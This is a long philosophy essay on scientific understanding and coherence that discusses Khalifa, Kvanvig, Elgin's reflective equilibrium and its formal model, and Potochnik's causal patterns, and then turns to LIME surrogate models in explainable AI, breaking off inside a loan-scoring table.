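The many testimonies Andy has heard seem to be the wrong kind of connection. They connect the bacterial theory to what experts say, whereas Betty's experiments connect it to what happens to ulcers. The first premise of the Connection Argument refers only to "relevant" propositions, and Kvanvig requires a large and comprehensive body of information. Andy has heard one sentence many times, so his information about ulcers is neither large nor comprehensive.

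Khalifa also considers the reply that Betty must have a lot of background knowledge, which makes her beliefs more coherent than they seem. He answers that we can always add more experts to Andy's case. This answer works if coherence depends on the number of connections, but not if Andy's connections are of the wrong kind. Khalifa could still ask how a coherentist decides which connections are relevant. If the coherentist picks the ones that help people tell good explanations from bad ones, she is relying on Khalifa's own account.

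Coherentists can also object that Khalifa has changed the subject. Kvanvig's requirement is mainly about objectual understanding, such as understanding diseases of the stomach, while the thesis that Khalifa attacks is about explanatory understanding, such as understanding why people have ulcers. Khalifa assumes that the first reduces to the second. He defends this assumption in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?* (2013), which argues that Kvanvig failed to show that such a reduction is impossible and proposes a way to carry it out.

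The reduction works well for some connections. A doctor who sees how infection, acid and ulcers are related can say why acid-reducing drugs heal ulcers without curing the disease, and this is another case of understanding-why. Other connections are harder to reduce. Researchers first placed the new bacterium in the genus *Campylobacter*, and later moved it to a new genus, *Helicobacter*, which also includes species that live in ferrets, cats and dogs. Someone who learns this seems to understand the bacterium a little better, even if she can't yet explain anything new. Khalifa suspects that most of his arguments would survive without the reduction. Eberhard's case surely would, since German doesn't help anyone understand the stomach either. Andy's case is less useful, because a coherentist can say Andy knows too little about the subject to understand it.

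The charge of redundancy is also weaker than it sounds. If comparing explanations always produces a web of connections, then anyone who understands ulcers in Khalifa's way has coherent beliefs about them, in the ordinary sense of the word. Kvanvig could accept this and still be a foundationalist about justification, because he can require people to grasp connections without claiming that all justification comes from them. He and Khalifa would then differ mostly about which activity serves the other. Kvanvig holds that comparing theories is valuable to understanding because it reveals how things fit together, whereas Khalifa holds that seeing how things fit together is valuable because it helps us find the right theory.

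## Elgin's reflective equilibrium

The researchers Khalifa describes choose between explanations of ulcers by running trials and checking whether chance could account for the results. Elgin asks why it is reasonable to trust such methods. She answers that the methods belong to the same network of commitments as the claims people use them to test, and that the whole network has to be coherent. On this view, coherence is a standard that people try to meet by changing what they accept, including their methods and their views about what is worth finding out, rather than something one person happens to notice among her beliefs about ulcers.

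Khalifa objects that a coherence requirement is redundant if scientists already follow it. Elgin could agree that they do, since she is trying to explain why passing scientists' existing tests has any epistemic value, not to add another test.

Elgin (2005), in *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology*, defines the standard of reflective equilibrium in two parts. A system of thought is in equilibrium if each of its parts makes sense given the others. The equilibrium is reflective if no available rival is more reasonable, judged by the commitments people started with. According to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed the idea to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics. Elgin applies it to everything people try to understand.

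### The stolen Latin book

Elgin's main example is the theft of Meg's Latin book from her school locker. Three students may have seen it happen, but nobody would rely on any one of them. Anne does proofs in her head and often can't tell what she saw from what she inferred, Ben forgets to wear his glasses, and Chauncy is a liar. But the three are not on speaking terms, and they all say that the thief had spiked green hair, which people wouldn't come up with by guessing what a book thief looks like. Elgin concludes that the best explanation of their agreement is that they are right.

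Three members of staff then seem to contradict the story. The geometry teacher saw a young man in a green hat. The hall monitor insists that the corridor was empty. The classics teacher says that students don't want Latin books enough to steal them. If the investigators had to take every report at face value, their account would now be incoherent. Elgin says they should assess these reports just as they assessed the students' reports. The geometry teacher is near-sighted and can't imagine anyone having green hair, so she probably mistook the hair for a hat. The monitor sometimes slips out to smoke, and the three students saw one another in the corridor. The classics teacher has a point, but the book is gone, and theft may still be the best explanation.

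Each of these decisions depends on a commitment about whom to trust and how far. People revise those commitments too. They learn that what they see from the corner of an eye is less reliable than what they see straight ahead, and that premonitions rarely come true. Elgin thinks this kind of learning also explains why one good observation can overturn a well-organized theory. Observations have no special authority at first, but people have found that beliefs based on them tend to hold up, and they now have a theory of vision that explains why.

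### From what people accept to what is acceptable

In an interview with the historian Ariane Tanner in *Understanding in Science and Elsewhere*, Elgin uses a more everyday example, the vitamins in vegetables, to describe the process roughly as follows.

1. People start with whatever they accept. Some think that asparagus is rich in vitamin C, perhaps because their mothers said so. Elgin calls such commitments initially tenable. They have a slight claim to belief, partly because people act on their beliefs and the actions often succeed.
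2. They look for conflicts and gaps. The same people may think that only tropical fruits contain vitamin C.
3. They revise. They can give up either claim, qualify one of them, or replace both. They can also add claims that they had no earlier reason to believe. Elgin says that physicists were right to accept positrons because a theory without them would have been much less coherent.
4. They compare the result with what they started from. Where they have given something up, they should be able to explain why it used to seem reasonable.
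5. They stop when the elements support one another and no available rival does better in light of the starting commitments. New evidence can start the process again.

Elgin requires only that an account be "rationally reconstructible" as the result of such a process (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), so nobody has to have gone through these steps in order. An account that meets this condition is acceptable, and its individual claims, methods and standards are acceptable because they belong to it.

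Elgin doesn't require close ties between all of a person's beliefs. Meg's beliefs about the pituitary gland may have little to do with her beliefs about parliamentary procedure. But the two sets must not contradict each other, and if Meg counts something as evidence in one area and ignores it in another, she needs a good reason. Mathematicians have a good reason for not testing claims about infinite sets by experiment. Astrologers make predictions about the world, so they have no good reason for not testing them. Their claims may support one another, but their predictions are either too vague to test or wrong.

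### Accepting and believing

Elgin bases this account on acceptance rather than belief, a distinction she takes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. In Cohen's sense, a person believes something if she tends to feel that it is true when she considers it. She accepts it if she is willing to use it as a premise, a basis for action or a rule of inference when she is trying to find something out, and to let others rely on it too. Gordon quotes Elgin's summary that acceptance is "not a disposition to represent, but a disposition to act".

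Belief and acceptance can each occur without the other. A doctor may be unable to shake the feeling that a patient has a rare disease and still refuse to use it in her diagnosis. A physicist can use the ideal gas law in her reasoning without believing that it is strictly true. Felicitous falsehoods can belong to an acceptable account because they can be accepted in this way.

Acceptance also suits a network that contains more than statements. Elgin points out that chemists accept the periodic table as a way of classifying substances, and that researchers accept standards for how much data is enough. A standard isn't true or false, so nobody can believe it the way they believe that whales are mammals. But people can adopt a bad standard and discover that it is bad when it keeps leading them to conclusions that don't hold up.

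For Elgin, accepting something requires being both willing and able to use it. In *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, Baumberger and Brun prefer to treat the ability as a separate requirement. A historian may be able to explain combustion by phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, without being committed to the theory. They add that a person could have good grounds for her account and still lack some abilities that understanding requires, such as the ability to act on the account.

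### The other inquirers

Elgin holds that you have to make sense of other people's opinions, so your commitments aren't in reflective equilibrium if they fit together only because you have ignored everyone who disagrees. If you think it is raining in Boston and I think it isn't, we have a conflict to resolve. If you heard a weather report and I was only guessing, I should defer to you.

The number of people who hold a view isn't enough to settle such conflicts. Elgin notes that most people's ideas about mass are pre-Newtonian. Physicists are far fewer, but they have better reasons for their views, so the rest of us should defer to them.

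Elgin adapts an idea of Kant's to explain what makes a community's verdicts worth having. A person should accept only what she could defend as a member of a community that makes its own rules of inquiry. Because the members have to persuade one another, she must find reasons that are good from their points of view as well as her own. The members must also be free and equal. Anyone may propose a serious hypothesis, and everyone has the same right to a hearing, whatever their prestige. Elgin admits that real communities are not like this, but she argues that they have a reason besides fairness to want to be, because a group that silences people loses whatever those people know.

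### What is needed besides coherence

In the interview Elgin says that "pure coherence is too easy", and that scientists will almost never produce a theory as coherent as *Barchester Towers*, a novel by Anthony Trollope. She therefore holds that coherence justifies an account only when the best explanation of the coherence is that the account is at least roughly true. The best explanation of a novel's coherence is the novelist's skill.

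Baumberger and Brun try to say more exactly what else is needed. They distinguish a person's commitments about a subject from the theory she uses to organize them, and set four conditions for reflective equilibrium:

1. **Agreement.** Her commitments, her theory and her background theories must fit together and support one another.
2. **Epistemic goals.** Her theory must serve the goals of her inquiry, such as simplicity, precision or breadth. Somebody who wants to know why cities become segregated at all should prefer a simple model. A planner who wants to predict what will happen in one district needs a detailed one, even if it is hard to follow.
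3. **Respect for input commitments.** These are the commitments she started with and any she picked up along the way, other than those she merely inferred from her theory. She may change as many as she likes if she can explain the changes and is still talking about the same subject. If a theory implied that hurting people for fun is right, we would conclude that it wasn't a theory of morality.
4. **Independent credibility.** Enough of the commitments she ends up with must have some support that doesn't come from their fit with the rest, for instance from observation or testimony.

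The second and third conditions are in tension. Someone who cared only about respecting her commitments would have little reason to revise them, while someone who cared only about simplicity might end up with an elegant theory of a different subject. The fourth condition differs from Elgin's requirement that people start from initially tenable commitments. If the school's custodian finds an empty bottle of green hair dye a week into the investigation, his report is credible even though it wasn't among anyone's initial commitments. A commitment that seemed credible at the start can also lose all its support.

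Elgin says that her view might count as either a coherence theory or a very weak foundationalism, and that the label doesn't matter. In *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, Van Cleve argues that it matters how weak the foundationalism is. Agreement among witnesses impresses us only if we know that they testified, he says, and it counts for little if we might be dreaming the whole trial. He concludes that beliefs about our own experiences and memories probably must be credible enough on their own to count as knowledge.

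Elgin replies in *Weaving the Web of Belief* that even these beliefs can be shaky. Standing on a railway platform, she seems to hear a distant whistle. Nobody else reacts, no train comes, and she remembers that she is prone to wishful thinking, so she decides she only imagined it. The example shows that other evidence can overturn a report of experience. But foundationalists like van Cleve can accept that, because they don't claim such reports are certain. Elgin also relies on what she sees the other passengers do. To answer van Cleve fully, she would have to show that those observations could start out with only slight credibility too.

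### A formal model

Critics have complained that the whole idea is too vague to guide anyone. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answer with a model that a computer can run. It contains a fixed list of claims, some of which imply others. A person's state consists of her commitments and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles drawn from the list. Three measures, each at most 1, grade the state:

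- **Account** = 1 − (d/N)². N is the number of claims on the list, not counting their negations. To get d, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the person hasn't accepted.
- **Systematicity** = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)². Here p is the number of principles, and q is the number of claims that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
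- **Faithfulness** = 1 − (e/N)², where e is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed.

The total is a weighted sum of account, systematicity and faithfulness, which Beisbart and colleagues weight at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1 in their main examples. The person first keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest total. Then she keeps the theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest total. She alternates until neither step changes anything.

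Beisbart and colleagues use seven abstract sentences. Suppose that these are about whales:

1. Whales are mammals.
2. Whales are fish.
3. Whales are warm-blooded.
4. Whales feed their young on milk.
5. Whales have backbones.
6. Whales breathe through gills.
7. Whales can smell under water.

The first claim implies that whales are warm-blooded, produce milk, have backbones and lack gills. The second implies that they have backbones and gills, can smell under water, and don't produce milk. Tom starts out believing that whales are warm-blooded fish with backbones that feed their young on milk, so his beliefs are inconsistent.

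| Tom's theory | Tom's commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whales are fish | Initial | 0.828 | 1 | 1 | 0.940 |
| Whales are mammals | Initial | 0.948 | 1 | 1 | 0.982 |
| Whales are mammals | Revised | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |

The mammal theory contradicts one of Tom's commitments, that whales are fish, which adds 1 to d. It also implies two claims he hasn't accepted, that whales are mammals and that they lack gills, which add 0.3 each. So d is 1.6, and account is 1 − (1.6/7)² = 0.948. This beats the fish theory, so Tom adopts the mammal theory. He then brings his commitments into line with it by accepting both new claims and denying that whales are fish. Reversing one initial commitment lowers his faithfulness to 1 − (1/7)² = 0.980, but the gain in account outweighs the loss, and no further change would help.

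No step can lower the total, and there are only finitely many states, so the process always ends. It can end below the highest possible total because the person never changes her theory and her commitments at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points on this network of claims, and 95% of the runs reached the highest possible total. In three quarters of those runs, the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88% of the runs reached the highest possible total.

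Later results are less clear-cut. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) simulated the original model and three variants under a much wider range of conditions. Each model's performance depended heavily on the number of claims and on the weights, and they drew no general conclusion about which model is best. They also examined other ways to measure systematicity. The original measure gives a perfect score to any theory with a single principle, however little follows from it.

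The model shows that reflective equilibrium can be a definite procedure, but it omits Baumberger and Brun's fourth condition. All of Tom's initial commitments count equally, whether he saw a whale feeding its calf or heard about it in a pub. Beisbart and colleagues say it would be easy to give commitments different weights.

### A well-adjusted falsehood

The omission matters in another of their cases. Suppose Ann starts with the last five claims on the list, so she thinks whales are warm-blooded, produce milk, and have backbones, gills and a sense of smell that works under water. Two final states now tie for the highest total, at 0.992, one in which whales are mammals and one in which they are fish.

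In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, a random choice between tied theories leads Ann to conclude that whales are fish. She first adopts two principles, that whales are fish and that they are warm-blooded. She gives up her belief about milk, because fish don't produce any. Next she drops the second principle to make her theory simpler, and finally she drops the belief that whales are warm-blooded, since nothing in her theory implies it any more. Each step improves her total score, yet she ends up with a neat, consistent and false account. If she had started with the accurate belief that whales lack gills, only the theory that whales are mammals would have scored highest.

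Elgin responds to such cases by arguing that fitting a falsehood into everything else a person accepts is harder than it looks. She imagines a father who blames his daughter's poor grades on teachers who, he thinks, can't see how brilliant she is. He overlooks her unfinished homework, although he would count it against any other child, so he breaks his own rules for judging students. A patient who thinks he is Napoleon in exile can take the nurses for courtiers, but he will have trouble explaining the lifts and the television.

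This works well against private delusions but less well against a mistake that a whole community of careful people shares. Baumberger and Brun imagine two sixteenth-century astronomers, a follower of Copernicus and a follower of Ptolemy, whose views are equally well adjusted and who are equally good at using them. The Copernican still understands the planets better. Baumberger and Brun conclude that understanding also needs a standard outside the equilibrium, though they use it to judge how good a person's understanding is, not whether she has any.

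Elgin's later work includes such a standard, since she requires understanding to have a "tether" to the facts. In 1996 she thought a tie to initially tenable commitments was enough. But Baumberger and Brun point out that she also rejects standards from outside a community's own practice, and they find the two positions hard to combine. They propose treating reflective equilibrium as a good but fallible reason to think an account is true enough, much as justification is a reason to think a belief is true. On this view, the Ptolemaic astronomer was reasonable to accept his theory even though it gave him a poorer understanding of the planets. This seems the best reading of Elgin, because it lets her keep her account of responsible inquiry without claiming that responsible people always get things right.

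### Several equilibria

Elgin grants that there may be more than one equilibrium. People who deal with the same conflicts in a different order can reach different equilibria. She thinks that in ethics they might agree on the most important rules but never on the reasons for them.

Elgin might hope that discussion would bring people closer together. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community whose members each reach equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult to get them to converge on a small number of equilibria. If communities also set their own standards, each may seem right by those standards. Elgin answers that outsiders can still judge a community's methods and claims by rough standards that apply everywhere. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds her discussion of this too brief.

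Elgin (2025) takes a more positive view of disagreement in her latest book, *Epistemic Ecology*. She regards responsible disagreement as an asset because it can expose and correct weaknesses in what people currently accept. This is plausible when both sides keep testing their views. It also means that a lasting disagreement over a question of fact, such as whether whales are fish, shows that at least one side has a mistake it hasn't found. At most one side can be right about whales, whereas two accounts of gases that suit different purposes can both remain acceptable.

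### The weight of current opinion

Critics such as Richard Brandt have argued that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, since people start from their own opinions and need a reason to give them up. In the formal model, how conservative it is depends on the weights. Tom gives up his belief that whales are fish because account has more weight than faithfulness. If we swap those two weights, the state with the highest total is one in which he adopts the mammal theory but still believes that whales are fish. Beisbart and colleagues wouldn't call that an equilibrium, because they also require the theory and the commitments to be consistent. But the example shows that somebody has to decide how much a person's starting opinions should count, and they leave open who decides and how.

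Elgin answers that the starting opinions have very little authority. A person may have to abandon any of them, including standards of evidence.

A subtler kind of conservatism remains. Baumberger and Brun warn that a series of small improvements can leave people in a state that no small change would improve, although a very different state would be better. To reach it, they must accept a worse fit for a while. A doctor who took up the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1983 would have had to do this, since nearly everyone believed that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach.

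In *Epistemic Ecology* (MIT Press, 2025), Elgin holds that whether a commitment is acceptable depends largely on whether it gives people the means to make further progress. The bacterial theory did this well, because it suggested treating ulcer patients with antibiotics and seeing whether the ulcers came back. Researchers could therefore have had good reason to work with it before it fitted the rest of what they accepted. Such promise is a weaker reason to believe a theory than to work with it, since a false theory can also suggest good experiments. In 1983 the theory's promise justified running the trials, but doctors needed the results before they could say they understood ulcers.

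## Potochnik's causal patterns and her case against coherence

Elgin wants her network of commitments to be coherent and to include felicitous falsehoods, such as the ideal gas law. Potochnik agrees that falsehoods can contribute directly to understanding, but thinks anyone who accepts this should stop expecting scientific representations to cohere. Her reason differs from Khalifa's. He thinks people who compare explanations carefully will have connected beliefs anyway, whereas she thinks good science produces representations that contradict one another.

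### Grasping a pattern that matters

Many causes contribute to any event, and they often affect one another, but people can only keep track of fairly simple regularities. Potochnik thinks scientists therefore look for causal patterns. The ideal gas law, for example, describes how heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure. This pattern is causal because it shows what would happen to the pressure if somebody changed the temperature, and like most causal patterns it has exceptions.

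On Potochnik's account, a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if she meets three conditions:

1. She grasps a causal pattern, which means that she appreciates how one thing depends on another and in what range of circumstances.
2. The phenomenon embodies the pattern.
3. The pattern is focal to her, meaning that it bears on what she wants to know.

Potochnik's example is a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day. The can embodies the gas-law pattern, because the gas inside it pushes harder as it warms. The scene also embodies the greenhouse effect, because sunlight warms the seats through the windows, and the seats give off infrared radiation that passes through the glass less easily than sunlight does. Someone who wonders why the can burst may need the gas law, while someone who wonders why the car is hotter than the street needs the greenhouse effect.

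Understanding is an epistemic achievement because the phenomenon must embody the pattern. A man who wrongly blames an arsonist for his house fire grasps a real pattern, since petrol and a match can burn down a house, but his fire did not embody it.

The hairspray example shows that embodiment can be partial. If the can held only gas, warming it from 20 °C to 60 °C would raise the pressure by about 14%. But many hairsprays contain a liquid propellant, such as butane, and more of it evaporates as the can warms, so the pressure of butane vapour above the liquid roughly triples over the same range. The can still embodies the rough pattern that heating raises pressure, but anyone who used the gas law to judge whether the can was safe would badly underestimate the danger.

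Because the pattern must be focal, understanding depends on the person who has it. In *Truth and Reality*, Potochnik describes a balloon whose pressure doubled when its volume halved. The ideal gas law explains this to someone who has forgotten how pressure depends on volume, but it doesn't help someone who remembers the law and thought the balloon had also become hot enough to pop.

Read literally, this requirement oddly implies that a chemist who understood why hairspray cans burst would stop understanding it when she lost interest in the question. I think the requirement works better as a condition on which explanation answers a person's question. In *The Diverse Aims of Science*, Potochnik argues that the role of interests does not make understanding objectionably subjective, because people's interests, training and mental limits are objective facts.

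### When a falsehood is acceptable

Potochnik also needs a way to tell useful falsehoods from harmful ones. Her test is that a posit, meaning anything that a representation claims or assumes, is acceptable if its divergence from the truth is insignificant. Whether it is insignificant depends on two things:

- **The posit's role in the representation.** A chemist may assume in a calculation that molecules don't attract one another, but she may not assert it in a theory of what gases are made of. Astrologers assert that the planets shape people's characters, so they can't excuse this falsehood as a mere assumption.
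- **The purpose of the representation.** This is Potochnik's addition to Elgin's account, although she notes that Elgin said something similar in 2004.

Potochnik applies the test to the infinite populations that biologists often assume. The assumption lets them ignore genetic drift, which is chance variation in how common a gene becomes. Suppose half of a population of asexual organisms carry a gene that gives them 10% more offspring on average. If the population were infinite, the carriers' share of the next generation would be exactly 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.50), or 52.4%. Chance typically moves this figure up or down by about half a percentage point in a population of 10,000, and by about five points in a population of 100.

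| What the biologist wants to represent | Infinite population assumed for 10,000 organisms | Infinite population assumed for 100 organisms |
|---|---|---|
| How selection favours the gene | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| How drift affects the gene | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Every important influence on the next generation | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

The top right entry may be surprising, because drift is a stronger influence than selection in a single generation of 100 organisms. But Potochnik allows biologists who study selection to ignore drift, as long as drift hasn't swamped selection's effect. On the standard model of drift, the gene still has a better than 99.9% chance of eventually taking over, so a biologist who wants to know why it took over can treat the population as infinite. There is also a 28% chance that carriers will make up less than half of the next generation. The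 infinite-population model rules this out, so she can't use it to explain that result if it happens.

Strevens thinks that an idealization correctly represents a factor as making no difference. Potochnik also allows scientists to idealize factors that did make a difference. Strevens could reply that drift made no difference to whether the gene took over, only to how long it took. This reply is less convincing for a gas whose molecules attract one another, making its pressure a little lower than the ideal gas law predicts. Potochnik thinks the law can still explain the gas's pressure.

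Morgan, reviewing Potochnik's book *Idealization and the Aims of Science* under the same title, worries that Potochnik is too permissive. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized biologists for assuming that natural selection explains practically every trait, when some traits are only side effects of others. Potochnik defends the biologists by saying that their models represent the role of selection and set other influences aside. Morgan objects that treating a side effect as an adaptation would produce misunderstanding. Potochnik can agree, because a trait that selection did not favour does not embody the causal pattern the models represent. Biologists therefore have to establish that selection acted on the trait before they can ignore other influences.

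### The argument against coherence

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People study the same phenomenon with different aims, and different aims make different causal patterns focal.
2. To bring out one pattern, scientists make false assumptions about causes that are incidental to it. Those causes may be central to another pattern.
3. Acceptable representations of the same phenomenon therefore often contradict one another.
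4. So we should not expect scientific representations to cohere.

For example, a biologist who studies selection may assume that a population is infinite, while a colleague who studies drift in the same population assumes that it has 100 members. Similarly, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation make opposite assumptions about whether molecules attract one another.

Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that removing such contradictions can make an explanation worse, though a defender of coherence might hope that a more complete theory will eventually remove them. For example, models from game theory can show how cooperation is beneficial among bacteria as well as among governments. These models assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success, which ignores how organisms inherit traits. Adding the genetics would make a model describe bacteria more accurately, but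 it would no longer show what bacteria have in common with governments.

Potochnik thinks this is a problem for Elgin, who holds that a representation is acceptable only if it belongs to an account in reflective equilibrium. If such an account must be consistent, it can't contain the assumptions of both biologists. Elgin would then have to exclude many of the falsehoods she set out to defend. Potochnik concludes that science gives us "piecemeal, interest-guided glimpses" of the world instead of a coherent account.

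Elgin has a good answer, because her network consists of things people accept, which they need not believe. A biologist can accept both the rule "treat the population as infinite when studying selection" and the rule "treat it as finite when studying drift", since the rules don't conflict. Danne mentions Potochnik's example of a rail map that spaces San Francisco's stations evenly along a straight line. A commuter can use that map on the train and an accurate street map after she gets off without being inconsistent. The maps are still inconsistent with each other, but the commuter's view of when to rely on each is coherent, and Potochnik's own test requires scientists to have such a view.

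The argument also assumes that idealizations are false, not just incomplete. A description of a population that omits drift is incomplete, but it doesn't contradict one that includes drift. In *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, Currie points out that many philosophers reserve "idealization" for distortions and call omissions "abstractions", and doubts that distortion is as widespread in science as Potochnik claims. *Misunderstanding idealization, truth, and understanding (1)*, an essay on the science website Mapping Ignorance, defines the term more narrowly still. It counts an assumption as an idealization only if it is a limiting case that scientists can approach by degrees, and usually know how to replace with something more realistic. The essay argues that if every departure from the truth counts, it is trivial that idealization is everywhere.

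Potochnik replies that models often can't just leave a factor out. A game-theory model has to include some way for strategies to spread, so it must make an assumption about inheritance, and the assumption it makes is false. This seems right for models that calculate a result, since a biologist can't run a simulation without choosing a population size. Explanations in words can leave out much more. So representations do contradict each other, but they may do so less often than Potochnik's broad definition of idealization suggests.

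Khalifa's account of idealization offers defenders of coherence another reply, although he is not one of them. In *Understanding, Truth, and Epistemic Goals*, he describes idealizations as false answers to irrelevant questions. A physicist who derives the ideal gas law is asking why it holds at low pressure and high temperature. She assumes that molecules don't interact in order to reach a true answer to that question, not to settle whether they interact. If only the true answers belong to her understanding, contradictions between idealizations do not make it incoherent.

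Potochnik objects that scientists often keep an idealized explanation after they have a more accurate one, which they wouldn't do if they wanted only truth. Khalifa can answer that the more accurate explanation may address a question the scientists aren't asking.

### Coherence within a single explanation

Potochnik's argument compares representations that serve different aims, so it has much less force against Kvanvig's coherence requirement, which concerns how a person connects the information she has about one subject.

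Potochnik's own account of explanation seems to require some coherence. Danne and Morgan both report that, in her book, the representation of a pattern, together with its assumptions, must entail the fact to be explained. Danne adds that this can't be strict logical entailment, because causal patterns have exceptions. In the balloon example, the gas law, the halved volume and a constant temperature together imply that the pressure doubles. If the explanation also assumed that the temperature had doubled, it would imply both that the pressure had doubled and that it had quadrupled. An explanation of this kind therefore needs consistent assumptions and an inference from them to the result, which are two of BonJour's criteria for coherence.

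One of Potochnik's examples is harder to fit to this standard. Physicists use closed orbit theory to explain how atoms absorb light in a strong magnetic field. The theory combines quantum mechanics with the assumption that electrons follow fixed orbits, which quantum mechanics rules out. Physicists avoid absurd results by limiting what they infer from the orbits. So even within one explanation, coherence may depend partly on rules about how to use an assumption.

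The hairspray example also shows why connections matter. Suppose a driver grasps the gas-law pattern and the greenhouse pattern but never connects them. She can't say why parking in the shade would have saved the can. Once she sees that heat trapped in the car warms the can, she can easily explain this. Potochnik could say that the driver has then grasped a third, more specific pattern that includes both causes. Kvanvig could accept this description, since he thinks understanding requires grasping such links.

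The same is true of larger subjects. A student of evolution doesn't have to reconcile a model that assumes an infinite population with one that assumes a finite population. But if she had memorized both models and couldn't say when to use either, or how drift can interfere with selection, she would be much like the student who memorized her thermodynamics textbook. Potochnik's argument does count against a version of Kvanvig's view that requires all the models a person uses to agree.

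Currie gives an example in which connections may matter even more. Male Komodo dragons can weigh 70 kilograms, though they live on a few Indonesian islands. One explanation is that cold-blooded animals need less food, so a small island can support larger predators if they are cold-blooded. According to a model by Burness, Diamond and Flannery, the island of Flores could support a warm-blooded top predator of only about 5 kilograms. The cold-bloodedness explanation fits Potochnik's account because it cites a pattern that holds for many animals and islands.

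Another explanation traces the dragons' history. Large monitor lizards spread out of Australia, the geography of the islands changed, the dragons' relatives went extinct, and the dragons found refuge on the islands. Several causal patterns contribute to this history, but Currie thinks that it is unified by following a single lineage, not by any of those patterns. Potochnik would say that such explanations describe very specific patterns, and she expects scientists to pursue them only in special circumstances, because they take a lot of work to develop and apply to few cases. Currie replies that they are common, and that they gain explanatory power by joining many causes into one history. If Currie is right, a person can understand the dragons by seeing how the episodes of their history are connected, even though no single pattern explains that history.

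### Knowledge of patterns and understanding of phenomena

Knowledge is factive, so nobody can know that PV = nRT holds exactly in a real balloon. But a person can know that the balloon embodies the pattern the law describes. Potochnik therefore holds that science yields knowledge of causal patterns, and that people understand phenomena through this knowledge.

This claim limits her case against coherence. If scientists know that selection spreads a useful gene and that drift can eliminate it, both claims are true, and truths can't contradict each other. The models contradict each other only in how they describe the population itself.

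Christopher Pincock worries that knowledge tied to one community's aims might be useless to anyone else. Potochnik, in *Different Ways to be a Realist*, answers that people's interests affect which patterns they find explanatory, but not which patterns exist. The hairspray can, for example, embodies the gas-law pattern even if everyone in the car is only wondering why it is so hot.

Potochnik also claims that science aims at understanding rather than truth. Currie objects that, on her own account, scientists seek truths about causal patterns. For example, Burness and his colleagues write that larger home ranges lead to lower population densities. This may not be strictly true of every population, but it can be simply true of the pattern. *Misunderstanding idealization, truth, and understanding (& 2)*, published by Mapping Ignorance, argues similarly that saying a model captures a causal pattern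 means saying it is true that it does. It adds that giving up some truth for another goal doesn't make truth unimportant. A research team may buy a cheap calculator that makes more mistakes than an expensive one, but it still cares about getting its sums right.

Potochnik "wholly" agrees with Currie that idealized representations can be true of patterns, but replies that the dispute is about whether explanations must be true of the phenomena they explain, and that no real gas consists of point particles. This reply defends her claim that a less accurate explanation can be better. It doesn't show that truth isn't an aim of science, since she also says science produces knowledge of patterns, and knowledge requires truth.

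Martín‑Villuendas (2025), in *Scientific Understanding*, presents this tension as a dilemma. Potochnik needs a way to distinguish representations that capture real patterns from those that don't. If she relies on truth, she has accepted the view she rejects, and if she doesn't, she has to provide another standard. Martín‑Villuendas thinks Potochnik tacitly relies on truth, and cites her statement that claims about causes must be approximately true.

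But Potochnik says that explanations need an accuracy requirement, and denies only that everything that contributes to an explanation must be true or approximately true. In the population example, the claim that the gene gives its carriers about 10% more offspring has to be nearly right, while the claim that the population is infinite does not. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it brings her view close to Khalifa's, and she accepts that he might classify it as quasi-factive.

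Potochnik and Khalifa still disagree about whether greater accuracy about the causes that made a difference always improves an explanation. Potochnik thinks Khalifa is committed to saying that it does, but she thinks added accuracy can hide the pattern a person is looking for. A student who watches a few generations of a simulated population of 100 might not notice that a gene is useful, because its frequency rises and falls so much. A calculation that assumes an infinite population makes the advantage obvious. But the simulation can teach her how often a useful gene becomes less common by chance, so the simpler model is better only for some of the questions she might ask.

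## Judging a simple model used to explain a complex one

Scientists often understand a gas or a population better with the help of a simplified model, and engineers try to explain machine-learning models in a similar way. When a model is too complicated to follow, they build a surrogate, a much simpler model that approximates it, and use the surrogate to draw conclusions about the original. A surrogate is nearly always partly false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that its falsehoods can be as useful as those of the ideal gas law. Critics think surrogates are more like the story about the arsonist, which makes sense of the fire but gives the wrong cause.

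### How LIME builds a surrogate

The classic example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It is local because it explains one output at a time, and model-agnostic because it only has to run the complex model, not look inside it. Suppose a bank's model has turned down a loan application. LIME then works roughly as follows:

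1. It makes many altered copies of the application, for instance by changing the applicant's debt or salary. If the input is a picture, it greys out parts of it.
2. It runs the bank's model on each copy and records the output.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the results. This is a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds everything up, and it usually includes only a few of the inputs.
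5. It reports the inputs with the largest multipliers as the most important ones for this decision.

Fleisher describes a case in which using a simple model to explain a complex one worked well. The complex model was good at telling wolves from huskies in pictures, but LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background. A developer who learns this can predict that the model will mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

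### A refused loan

To see what a surrogate gets right and wrong, suppose that the complex model multiplies x, an applicant's debt in tens of thousands of dollars, by y, the interest rate on it in per cent. The score is then the interest she pays each year, in hundreds of dollars. The bank refuses anyone who scores 2.8 or more. Rosa owes $10,000 at 3%, so she scores 3 and the bank refuses her.

Four altered copies of her application, all equally close to the original, are enough to build a surrogate.

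| Debt (x) | Rate (y) | Score |
|---|---|---|
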